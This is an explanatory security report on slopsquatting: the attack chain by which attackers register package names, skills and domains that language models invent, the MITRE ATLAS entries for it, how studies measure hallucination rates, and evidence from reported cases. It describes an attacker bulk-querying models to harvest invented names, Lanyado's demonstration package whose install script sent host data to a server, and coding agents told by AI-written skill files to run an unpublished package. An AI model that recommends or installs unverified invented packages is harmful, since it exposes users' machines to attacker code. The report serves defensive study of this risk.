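# Registering names that language models invent: slopsquatting and MITRE ATLAS techniques AML.T0062 and AML.T0060

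## How an invented name becomes an attack

Slopsquatting is registering a software package name because large language models (LLMs) tend to invent it. LLMs sometimes hallucinate, which means they make something up and present it as fact. When an LLM tells a user to install a package that nobody has published, anyone who notices can publish something under that name, and the next user who gets the same advice may install it. The same trick can be used with web addresses, code repositories and email addresses. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit MITRE, lists the two steps as separate techniques, Discover LLM Hallucinations (AML.T0062) and Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060).

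A hallucinated entity is a named thing that a model refers to although nothing exists under that name or address. If it is a software package, the usual term is package hallucination. Packages get most of the attention because a single install command can put a stranger's code on a computer.

### What installing a package does

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They install ready-made packages by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an account can publish there, and a name usually belongs to whoever claims it first. Because the install command receives only a name, it fetches whatever package is under that name at the time and cannot check whether it is the one the user meant.

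Package authors can also attach scripts that run during installation, for legitimate purposes such as compiling parts of the package for the user's machine. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists three kinds (preinstall, install and postinstall) that npm used to run automatically for every dependency. Version 12 reached general release in July 2026, and according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), it runs these scripts only if the user explicitly allows them.

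This is a real improvement, but it blocks only one of the two ways a package's code can run. People install packages to use them, and once the user's program loads the package, the package's code runs with that program's permissions. The new default also doesn't protect people who use older versions of npm or other registries' tools.

### Why a model produces a name that does not exist

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment of text, given the question and the text so far, then picking one and repeating. The probability of a whole package name is therefore the product of the probabilities of its fragments, each conditional on what precedes it. Package names typically join a product name, a language name and a word for the task in one of a few familiar ways. A name built from common fragments in a common order can be highly probable even if the whole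 name never occurred in the training data. This procedure does not include looking the name up. As the open-source developer Andrew Nesbitt points out, some of the predicted names match real packages and some do not.

In *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, a post for the security company Vulcan Cyber, Bar Lanyado (2023) suggested two more specific causes. The model might guess a package name from the name of a repository it had encountered on GitHub or a similar site. Or it might recommend a package that has since disappeared, because the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT had training data only up to September 2021. In the second case the name is outdated rather than invented, but an attacker can still exploit it if the registry lets someone else take the old name.

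The same mechanism explains why the errors recur. The same question produces the same probabilities, so a name that a model invented once has a fair chance of appearing again, though this isn't certain because models usually choose among the likely fragments partly at random. The attack depends on this recurrence, since nobody could profit by registering a name that never came up again. A model's repeatability is how often it repeats an invented name when given the same question. Different models can also invent the same names, which is plausible given how much public code and documentation their training data must share.

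### The six stages and what they need

The attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker finds an invented name, by putting ordinary programming questions to a model in bulk and looking up each recommended package in the registry.
2. The attacker registers the name and publishes a package under it.
3. A user, who has never had any contact with the attacker, asks a similar question.
4. The model repeats the name.
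5. The user installs the package. A coding agent, an AI system that writes code and can also run commands, may do this on the user's behalf.
6. The package's code runs, either during installation or when a program loads it.

The attacker does all the work in the first two stages and then waits. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model or slip instructions into the user's conversation; the model can give the answer it would have given anyway. Before stage 2, an existence check (looking a name up in the registry before installing it) would have exposed the mistake, and the install command would have failed with an error. After stage 2, the name exists in the registry, so the check passes and the command succeeds.

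These stages imply four conditions for the attack to work. The name must be unclaimed. It must also be registrable, meaning that the registry's rules let an outsider claim it. The model must repeat the name to other people, and one of them must install the package and let its code run.

Many invented names are unclaimed, but an outsider still cannot register them. Lanyado found this with Go and .NET in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a follow-up he published in March 2024 after moving to Lasso Security. Go has no central registry, and its packages sit at addresses on code-hosting sites or private domains. Many of the invented Go packages pointed to a nonexistent repository under an existing username, or to a domain somebody already owned, so an outsider could not have put anything there. .NET has a central registry, but it reserves certain prefixes for their owners, including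 Microsoft and Google, and many of the invented names began with one. A raw count of invented names therefore overstates how many an attacker could use, by an amount that depends on the language.

The first two conditions are yes-or-no matters. The other two come in degrees, and they multiply. Suppose users put *N* relevant questions to a model while the attacker's package is online, a share *r* of the answers contain the name, and users follow a share *a* of those answers through to installation. The expected number of installations is then

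*N* × *r* × *a*

Suppose, with made-up figures, that users ask 10,000 questions, an invented name turns up in 5% of the answers, and one in ten users who see it follows the advice. That gives 50 users who follow it. A rarely repeated name can therefore be worth registering if the question that produces it is very common, while even a name that a model repeats every time is worthless if hardly anyone asks the question. Measurements of models mainly help estimate *r* and give little information about *N* or *a*, which depend on what people ask and how carefully they read the answers.

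### A worked example: Lanyado's 2023 study

Lanyado's study is a useful example because it covers every stage of the attack. He took the first 100 questions on each of more than 40 subjects, such as parsing, web scraping and particular products, from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers post questions. He sorted them by programming language and kept only the "how to" questions. He then sent these to GPT-3.5 through its API, which lets a program submit questions automatically, reasoning that an attacker would do the same to collect as many names as possible quickly. After each answer, he asked for more packages that served the same purpose. A script extracted the package names from the install commands, and he checked whether each one existed.

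| Language | Questions | Questions that drew at least one unpublished package | Share | Unpublished packages in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node.js | 201 | more than 40 | about 20% or more | more than 50 |
| Python | 227 | more than 80 | about 35% or more | more than 100 |
| Both | 428 | more than 120 | about 28% or more | more than 150 |

The shares are lower bounds, since the post gives only "more than" figures. They also differ from the chance that a single answer contains an invented name, because each question got two answers. The second came from asking the model for more suggestions after it had presumably offered its best ones, which seems likely to raise the count. Asking again makes sense for an attacker, but it probably makes the shares overstate how often an ordinary user would meet an invented name.

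In his 2024 post, Lanyado wrote that the earlier study had 457 questions and that almost 30% of them drew an invented package, but the figures in his 2023 post add up to 428 questions. He doesn't explain the other 29 in either post. The difference matters little, because 120 questions are 28% of 428 and 26% of 457, and the true count was somewhat above 120.

In the second half of the study, Lanyado demonstrated the attack. GPT-3.5 had recommended an npm package called "arangodb", which did not exist at the time. ArangoDB is a real database product, so a programmer would expect a package of that name to exist. Lanyado published a harmless package under the name, with a preinstall script that sent the computer's name, the package's name and the folder it was in back to a server. He then opened a new conversation, posing as an unsuspecting user, and asked a similar question. The model recommended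 "arangodb" again. When he installed it, the script ran and the server received the data.

The demonstration shows that the attack can work from start to finish, but he played both attacker and victim and used only one name and one question, so it does not measure *r* or *a*. In the 2024 study, he asked the same questions repeatedly to see how often the names came back, and published an empty package, "huggingface-cli", to see whether strangers would download it. The script he used in 2023 would no longer run by default under npm version 12, although code that runs when a program loads the package still would.

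Krishna and Galinkin (2025), of the University of Waterloo and NVIDIA, cite Lanyado's 2023 work when they say that attackers can use such names to compromise software written with language models.

### Two older attacks, and a new word

Slopsquatting is one of several attacks in which the victim asks a registry for one thing and gets another. These attacks differ in where the wrong name comes from.

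In typosquatting, the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype the name. *Slopsquatting*, a technical brief from the security company Trend Micro, notes that in slopsquatting the error comes from the AI instead of the person typing. A misspelling closely resembles a famous name, so a registry or scanner can look for near-matches. Lanyado gave this as a reason for attackers to prefer invented names, since familiar tricks like typosquatting are already detectable. An invented name need not resemble any existing package. Careful typing doesn't help either, because the user copies the name exactly as the model gave it.

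Dependency confusion uses a correct package name and exploits how an install tool chooses between two sources. A company uses an internal package from its own private registry, and an attacker publishes a package with the same name on a public one. Some install tools check both registries and install the copy with the higher version number, so the attacker gives the public copy a very high one. According to Nesbitt, the security researcher Alex Birsan, who made the method public in February 2021, used it to get into more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw. Birsan had to search leaked files and error messages for internal names, which was slow.

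The two could in theory combine. A model might suggest the name of a company's internal package, learned from leaked code or generated by chance, to a programmer at that company after an attacker has registered the name publicly. Nesbitt, who proposed this, calls it speculative and knew of no documented case.

The attack was known before the word "slopsquatting", which came from a conversation in April 2025 between Nesbitt and Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing registries' logs of failed requests, which show what non-existent packages people are trying to install and hence which names would be most valuable to an attacker. Nesbitt remarked that the practice needed a good name, Larson suggested one, and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon. Cimpanu (2025) reported on 11 April, in *AI slopsquatting... it's coming!*, that the word merges "typosquatting"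 with "AI slop". The next day Willison (2025) reproduced Nesbitt's definition, in which a model invents a package name and "a bad actor registers it maliciously". Researchers such as Lanyado have also registered invented names, so a registered name is not in itself evidence of an attack.

### The ATLAS entries

MITRE had catalogued the method a month before it acquired that name. The two entries in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), as they stood in the July 2026 release, are these:

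| | AML.T0062, Discover LLM Hallucinations | AML.T0060, Publish Hallucinated Entities |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Prompts language models and picks out entities with no real-world source | Creates an entity under the attacker's control that matches the invented one |
| What it covers | Software packages, commands, URLs, organization names, email addresses | Package names, commands, URLs, company names, email addresses |
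| Tactic | Discovery (AML.TA0008) | Resource Development (AML.TA0003) |
| Date added | 12 March 2025 | 12 March 2025 |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |

In ATLAS, a tactic is the purpose a technique serves. AML.T0060 fits well under Resource Development, which covers setting up what the attacker will need later. AML.T0062 fits less well under Discovery, which MITRE describes as learning about a system and its internal network, often after a break-in. Someone looking for invented names can query a public model without accessing the victim's systems, so the victim's logs will normally hold no trace of the technique. A defender who takes Discovery to mean that an intruder is already inside would look for it in the wrong place.

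MITRE introduced the maturity grade in September 2025, and its *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The grade of "Demonstrated" reflects the cases MITRE has accepted into the catalogue, so it does not establish that no real attack has occurred. It could also change quickly, because ATLAS moved to monthly releases in 2026, as Cunningham and Dotter announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026).

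The supporting case study, AML.CS0022 or "ChatGPT Package Hallucination", combines Lanyado's work at Vulcan Cyber with his later work at Lasso Security. MITRE classes it as an exercise, not an incident. It is dated June 2024, although the two posts appeared in June 2023 and March 2024. Its six steps divide the attack differently from the stages above: the attacker gets access to the model's API, finds an invented name and publishes a package under it, then the victim downloads the package, the code runs, and harm follows. The single download step includes the user's question, the model's repetition of the name and the decision to install. The attacker controls none of these, and the attack can fail at each.

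## How to measure how often models invent package names

Published figures for how often language models invent package names run from 0.22% to more than 90%. Models do differ, but much of that spread comes from what researchers asked, how they set up the models and how they counted. The studies follow roughly the same five steps:

1. Choose prompts, the programming questions to put to the model.
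2. Generate answers, and record which model gave them, when, and with what settings.
3. Extract the package names from the answers.
4. Check each name against the package registry as it stood when the model answered.
5. Choose a unit, such as the share of package mentions or the share of answers, and calculate the rate.

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), which used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Churilov (2026) put the same prompts to five newer models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Version 4 of his paper, from November 2026, replaces every figure in versions 1 to 3, including the range of 4.62% to 6.10% that still appears in older write-ups. His corrections also indicate how much each kind of mistake matters.

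### Prompts and settings

Spracklen and colleagues used popular Stack Overflow questions, plus questions that a language model wrote from the descriptions of real packages. In Churilov's replication, the models invented 2.28% and 3.10% of the packages they named in answering the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, and 4.79% and 5.44% for the two synthetic sets. The synthetic rates may be higher because each question describes what one particular package does, and a model that hasn't learned that package's name has to guess. It isn't clear which kind of question is closer to what programmers ask.

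With a small prompt set, a few answers or questions can noticeably change the measured rate. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) combined 13 tasks with seven wordings and asked each question five times, for 455 answers per model and language. Their lowest rate, 0.22%, represents one answer out of 455. They also found that models invented packages nearly twice as often when the question explicitly called for something fictional, so a few such questions can raise the average.

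The main setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next token. Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented package names more often at higher temperatures. It can also be uncertain which model is being tested. Churilov requested a nominal V3.2 model from DeepSeek's service, but some answers came back with a different model identifier.

### Extracting the names

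A researcher can read package names from install commands or import statements, or ask the model to list them. Install commands give the clearest evidence because users can copy and run them unchanged, but many answers contain code without an install command.

Import statements are harder to interpret because they contain a module's name, which may differ from the name of the package that supplies it. For example, a Python programmer installs "scikit-learn" but writes "import sklearn". A researcher who looks up module names in the registry will mistake some correct code for hallucinations.

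Churilov's largest error was counting module names of real packages as invented packages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, his correction reduced the count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 he removed, 189 were module names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 were uncertain and one was a spelling variant. He now excludes a module name if a public mapping links it to an existing package, unless a model also gave it as something to install. The mapping covers only about 1,157 names, so his count probably still includes some correct imports, but it omits packages installed with tools other than pip and npm.

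In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a summary of their study, Spracklen and colleagues explain that they considered code alone too unreliable a source of package names. They read install commands, showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, and separately asked which packages would help with the original question. Their rates therefore include many names that a user would see only after asking for a list.

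Researchers who ask models for lists of packages can also mistake standard-library modules for invented packages. These modules, such as "os" and "json", come with Python, so nobody needs to install them and they are not on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small models for package lists and found that counting these modules as missing raised the measured rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 32.3%. The error reached 9.4 percentage points with one of the defenses they tested. Churilov found no standard-library modules among his candidates, so this error depends heavily on how a researcher collects the names.

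### Checking the registry

The simplest check compares the names with a saved list of everything in the registry. If the list is older than the answers, the check marks recently published packages as invented. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used lists from 2025 for answers generated in April 2026, and so wrongly classed 161 existing packages as hallucinations.

Looking names up today causes the opposite error, because somebody may have registered an invented name since the model produced it. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date in the live registries with the date of the model's answer. He used two lookup methods for each registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all the lookups agreed. If lookups returned server errors or conflicting results, he classified the name as unknown.

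Krishna and colleagues instead count a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about it. This definition catches a name that an attacker has already registered. Churilov counts names that did not yet exist when the model gave them. A package published after training ended but before the model answered is therefore invented by Krishna and colleagues' definition and real by Churilov's.

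*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a detector for coding models that run on a user's own computer. It judges a package by its metadata as well as by whether it exists. Such a detector may be useful for warning people, but it can flag packages that exist, so its output is not a rate of invented names.

### Choosing the unit

The mention-level rate is the share of package references that point to nonexistent packages. The generation-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such reference. The two rates can be quite different for the same data.

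Churilov put 39,969 prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 and got 1,098 invented mentions, covering 605 distinct names. That is 3.63% of mentions, which implies about 30,250 mentions in total, or 0.757 per answer. The generation-level rate is 2.34%, which implies that about 935 answers contained an invented name, with an average of 1.174 invented mentions in each. The two rates are related as follows:

generation-level rate = mention-level rate × mentions per answer ÷ invented mentions per affected answer

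2.34% ≈ 3.63% × 0.757 ÷ 1.174

The generation-level rate is lower here because many answers mention no package. It can be much higher than the mention-level rate when answers mention many packages. For example, if an answer lists ten packages and each has an independent 5% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is about 40%.

Refusals also affect the generation-level rate. Of Churilov's five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level rate (5.02%) but the lowest generation-level rate (2.15%), because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of prompts. About 3.1% of its usable answers contained an invented name, which would put it in the middle of the five.

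Djire and colleagues also calculate the invented share for each prompt and average the results, which stops long lists from dominating the average. For Alibaba's small Qwen-1.5b model on Rust, this average is 39.8%, while the mention-level rate is 63.1%.

Writers can easily lose track of the unit when they repeat a figure. Spracklen and colleagues collected 2.23 million package mentions, of which 19.7% were invented. Daniel Vaughan's blog post *Slopsquatting* (2026) instead describes 2.23 million code samples, 19.7% of which contained an invented package, which is a different and unsupported claim.

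These units count all invented names together. The *r* in the formula for expected installations is instead the chance that an answer to a relevant question contains one particular name, and estimating it requires asking the same question repeatedly.

### The 2024 baseline and repeatability

In Spracklen and colleagues' study, the average mention-level rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The overall rate of 19.7% is close to the open-source average because most of the models in the sample were open-source, so it does not describe a typical commercial assistant. The models invented 205,474 distinct names, 81% of which were each invented by only one model.

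To measure repeatability, the researchers took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name came back every time in 43% of cases and more than once in 58%. Names therefore tended to recur either every time or at most once, with only 15% in between. An attacker can find the names that recur reliably with little effort by rerunning the same prompts.

In his 2024 study, Lanyado put 47,803 "how to" questions about five programming languages to four models, with instructions to admit when they didn't know the answer. The models invented packages at rates of 22.2% for GPT-3.5, 24.2% for GPT-4, 29.1% for Cohere's Coral and 64.5% for Google's Gemini Pro. He also tested repeatability by asking each model 20 questions that had produced an invented package, 100 times each. Repeatability ranged from 13.6% for GPT-3.5 to 24.2% for Coral.

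Lanyado's rates appear to be the share of questions whose answers include at least one invented package, as in his 2023 study. Spracklen and colleagues report the share of package mentions that are invented, so the two sets of rates cannot be compared directly. Converting between them would require the number of packages per answer, which Lanyado doesn't report. His questions also covered Go and .NET, where he found especially many invented names.

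The repeatability figures are harder to reconcile. If 43% of names reappear every time, the average name must reappear at least 43% of the time, well above Lanyado's highest figure. The gap could come from his different models, his use of only 20 questions, or his percentage, which he doesn't define precisely. Both tests also started with names that had already appeared once, which favors names that appear often. This selection suits a study of attacks, because attackers find names the same way. But real users word their questions differently, and neither test measured whether a name still appears when the question is reworded.

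Spracklen and colleagues also compared the invented names with real ones by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. Nearly half were six or more edits from any real package, so a scanner built to catch typosquatting would miss many of them.

### Churilov's 2026 replication

Churilov ran five models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers, one from each model for each prompt, except for five missing answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table's Python and JavaScript columns show mention-level rates.

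| Model | Invented mentions | Mention-level rate | Generation-level rate | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,098 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,407 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,625 | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,251 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 982 | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

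All five mention-level rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%. Churilov concludes that the newest models he tested are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, and that the gap between open and commercial frontier models has closed. His evidence for the second conclusion is one open model, DeepSeek V3.2. The comparison over time is also only approximate. He used the same prompts and unit of measurement as Spracklen and colleagues, but he took package names from import statements, while they asked models to list packages.

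The different extraction method might also help explain Churilov's most surprising result, that every model invented more names in Python than in JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues had found more in JavaScript. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's. But Krishna and colleagues, who also read import statements, had already found Python worse on average with models from 2024, while Djire and colleagues asked for lists and found JavaScript slightly worse. So which language does worse seems to correlate with the extraction method at least as closely as with the age of the models. Mismatched module names, which Churilov could only partly remove, raise only the Python rate.

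Churilov measured cross-model overlap by dividing the number of invented names that two models share by the number that either produced. This ratio averaged 0.219 over all pairs and was highest, at 0.342, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of 1,005 names. All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm.

Those 104 shared names are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in his data but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Most names that only one model produces appear rarely, while the shared ones recur often. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of names were each produced by only one model. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the percentage gives a name that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared hundreds of times.

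Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package. The models weren't necessarily misspelling those packages. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a plausible new name will often be close to an existing one by chance. If Churilov allowed two edits instead of one, the count would rise from 54 to 81.

The whole run cost about $1,160 in API fees, including those for a partial run he discarded. DeepSeek's 39,969 answers cost only $11 and contained 1,251 mentions of invented packages. So cost is hardly an obstacle for an attacker, or for a company that wants to test the model it uses.

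### Other languages and smaller models

Small open models invent package names much more often than Churilov's five, and models seem to invent them more often for Ruby and Rust than for Python. Each average below covers several models, and the rows use different units, so figures can be safely compared only within a row.

| Study | Unit | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
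| Krishna and colleagues, 11 models | Share of answers | 23.1% | 14.7% | not tested | 24.7% |
| Djire and colleagues, 8 small models | Share of mentions | 24.7% | 28.4% | 38.2% | 43.6% |

Djire and colleagues found that the larger model in a family invented packages less often. For example, the overall rate fell from 39.2% in the smaller DeepSeek-Coder model to 20.9% in the larger one, and from 38.2% to 18.4% between the two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Krishna and colleagues also found lower rates in larger models. Companies that run a small model on their own computers to keep code private may therefore get a higher rate of invented packages.

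In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and three open models. They classed 22.23% of the models' references to crates (Rust packages) as invented. Neither model size nor temperature significantly affected this rate.

That figure is questionable. The researchers themselves found that 45.47% of the supposedly invented crates were real modules, mostly from Rust's standard library. Their extraction rule treats a name before a double colon as a crate, but correct Rust code also puts an imported module's name there. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are the letter "t" followed by the name of a standard Rust type. The extraction script seems to have mistaken a tab character, often written as `\t` in code, for the letter "t". Such errors would affect every model about equally, which could explain why size and temperature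 seemed not to matter.

Zheng and colleagues point out that Rust downloads a crate only if the project's configuration file lists it. An invented crate in Rust source code therefore does not install anything by itself, and the share of code references is a poor guide to how often an installation would follow.

### Newer models and coding agents

The models Churilov tested came out between October 2025 and March 2026 and are no longer the newest. In January 2025, Spracklen and colleagues released the prompts he used, so the models may have been trained on them. That would make the measured rates too low. Churilov did not check this with new prompts.

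More importantly, his models had no access to a registry or the web. A coding agent can look up a package before recommending it, or try to install it and see an error. Trend Micro examined agents including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor, and found that live checks reduce but do not eliminate the risk of invented packages. Rates measured on models without these tools probably overstate how often such agents end up with a package that doesn't exist.

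A larger study of agents covers skills, which are add-ons that give an agent instructions or tools for a particular task. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), Yuan and colleagues gave 15,000 prompts to four plain models and eight agent setups in July 2026 to measure how often they recommended unpublished skills. The same procedure could be used for packages, but the skill rates can't substitute for package rates because models have had much less time to learn the names of real skills.

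## How to tell whether invented names are being exploited

High rates of invented names show that attackers have an opportunity, but not that anyone is using it. Reports of real attacks often blur this. For example, a security company may find malware under a plausible package name and conclude that the attacker got the name from a model. Four separate things need evidence:

| What a case may establish | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
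|---|---|---|
| Invention: a model produced the name before anything existed under it | A saved answer or file that is older than the registration | A name that sounds like a model's invention |
| Registration: someone then claimed the name | The creation date in the registry | A package that exists today, with no date |
| Fetching: people or agents downloaded it | Downloads well above what automated scanners generate | A raw download count |
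| Harm through a model: it damaged someone whom a model had sent there | The model's answer, plus traces on the victim's machine | Malware and a download count |

None of the public cases below establishes all four.

### Two names that researchers claimed first

During his 2024 study, Lanyado noticed that models recommended a nonexistent Python package called "huggingface-cli". He published an empty package under that name and a dummy package under a meaningless one. Security scanners and mirrors (servers that copy the registry) download new packages automatically, so he used the dummy to estimate how many downloads were automated. Lanyado counted more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of "huggingface-cli" in three months. He did not publish the dummy's count, so readers cannot check how many automated downloads he subtracted.

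The larger problem is that a download count doesn't show why anyone downloaded the package. The real `huggingface-cli` is a command that comes in a package called "huggingface_hub", as Durnas explains in *What is Slopsquatting?*, so someone who knew the command could easily have guessed the wrong package name without asking a model. Lanyado also found instructions to install his package in the README (the introductory page) of an Alibaba research repository, and anyone who followed them would have added to the count. A model may have supplied the name to whoever wrote the instructions, but Lanyado doesn't show this. Automated builds can also download the same package many times, so 30,000 downloads could represent far fewer people. The case is good evidence that a model invented the name and that the package registered under it was downloaded, but the number of downloads that a model caused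 is unknown.

The origin of the name is clearer in a case from January 2026. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that he searched npm and GitHub for commands that named unpublished packages. One name, "react-codeshift", appeared in 237 GitHub repositories. It looks like a blend of two real packages, "jscodeshift" and "react-codemod". Eriksen traced it to a single change to one repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 AI-written skills. At least two included instructions for coding agents to run the package with npx, which downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. Other users then copied the repository, and one translated the instructions into Japanese.

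Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026 and published a harmless placeholder. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 in total over the next five. He says that unused packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none afterwards, so he attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but npm's download statistics don't identify who downloaded a package, and a few curious people could produce the same numbers.

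Eriksen's baseline also makes Lanyado's claim more credible, because scanners that behave this way could not account for 30,000 downloads. However, Eriksen measured npm, while Lanyado used PyPI.

The "react-codeshift" case also differs from the attack described at the start of this report because a model had to invent the name only once. People then spread it by copying files, and agents read it in those files instead of inventing it again. This route therefore works even if models rarely invent the same name twice. An attacker could also find such names by searching public code, as Eriksen did, without querying a model.

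### How often strangers register invented names

Churilov's registry checks provide the broadest evidence on registration. Of the 2,282 distinct names that his five models invented in April 2026, Churilov found that 25, or about 1.1%, had acquired an owner by 7 November. He judged these packages mainly from registry records:

| What the registration turned out to be | Names |
|---|---|
| Published package whose contents he did not inspect | 22 |
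| Malware that npm had since removed | 1 |
| Placeholder that its publisher described as a name reservation | 1 |
| Empty package | 1 |

One malicious registration is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 23. It is also unclear whether a model's inventing a name makes anyone more likely to register it. Developers constantly publish new packages with ordinary descriptive names, and some will match a model's inventions by chance. Measuring any effect would require a comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had produced, which Churilov did not have.

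A mistake did give him a comparison group for a different question, whether attackers look for published lists of invented names. He had sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket a report listing the names that all five models invented. A day later, on 30 April, he accidentally made the list public, and it stayed public until 7 November. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. In his main comparison, strangers registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished names that four of the five models had invented. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.9 percentage points fewer registrations among the published names to 2.5 points more.

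This result is only weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe. People downloaded the archived copy only 20 times, so perhaps no attacker saw it. The groups were also so small that Churilov could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

His models also generated at least 23 names that had hosted malware before he ran the models, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had already removed the malware. The 2,282 names exclude these because packages had previously existed under them. These cases show that a model can generate the same name an attacker chose, but they don't show which came first. The attackers may have taken the names from older models, or picked them because they sounded plausible. The models' training data may also have included web pages that mentioned the malicious packages.

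Even a formal malware record does not prove a criminal attack. Churilov relied on OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities that also lists malicious packages. According to OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks such packages, 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV from October 2024 to January 2025 came from bug-bounty researchers, who look for security flaws for rewards.

### Reported attacks in which the name's origin is unproven

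PhantomRaven is the best-known campaign labelled slopsquatting. In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with a combined total of more than 86,000 downloads. The company said that the publisher had chosen names that models hallucinate, and that victims had installed the packages on the advice of AI assistants. As evidence for the second claim, it cited other packages that listed PhantomRaven packages as dependencies. This shows that developers used the packages, but not who or what had recommended them. Koi Security presented no model output from before the registrations.

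The names have a simpler explanation. One of them, "unused-imports", is the real package name "eslint-plugin-unused-imports" without its prefix. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) describe 88 more packages and also call them slopsquatting. But they say many of the names were chosen in case developers left out part of the real name when typing it, a mistake people can make without a language model. Other names imitate a company's private packages, as in dependency confusion.

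The publisher's motive is also disputed. In March 2026 the publisher contacted Misal and Raj and denied malicious intent, saying the data was meant to show organizations that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj report that the code collected email addresses and details of the computers it ran on, but does not appear to have taken passwords or other secrets. They still object to the publisher's methods, because the packages did not tell users about an experiment and the publisher could change the code remotely at any time. PhantomRaven is therefore solid evidence of registration, fetching and some intrusion, but its link to language models is a guess.

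Durnas, who also writes for Aikido, is more cautious about the same names. She reports that "unused-imports" still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and says developers may be following AI advice, reinstalling a project that already depends on it, or reading outdated documentation. She thinks slopsquatting is probably happening but says Aikido can't prove what attackers intend with such names.

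A larger campaign followed in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes an attacker who published more than 700 packages in 48 hours. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* later put the total at 846. The packages clearly contained malware, which stole data and gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The malware ran when a program loaded the package, without an installation script, so the new default in npm version 12 would not have stopped it.

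The headline calls the campaign slopsquatting, but Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, one of its finders, told The Hacker News (2026) that the names appeared to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The difference matters to defenders because an attacker can generate hundreds of plausible names with a model or a simple script, and models may never recommend those names to anyone else. To settle the question, someone would have to find the names in model answers that predate the campaign.

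The report that comes closest to showing harm through a model is secondhand. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, writes that a coding agent recommended a malicious package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. The company requires staff to check AI-recommended packages by hand, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the source repository was only days old. Churchill says the model had invented the name and an attacker had registered it first, but his account doesn't name the package or give evidence for that order of events. The agent might instead have found the package in a web search, which would be a different problem.

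### Web domains

In 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied web domains that models invent. It used the term "phantom squatting" for attackers registering such domains. The team gave 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models released in April and June 2025, and collected 2.1 million distinct URLs. About 37% of these led nowhere. The team designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses of models, so ordinary users would probably see a lower rate.

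The team then watched to see whether anyone registered the unowned domains. It reports that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after the models produced them, but the shortest gap among the cases it describes is 23 days.

| Organization imitated | When someone registered the domain | Detail that affects the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after the model produced it | The attacker had already prepared the fake site |
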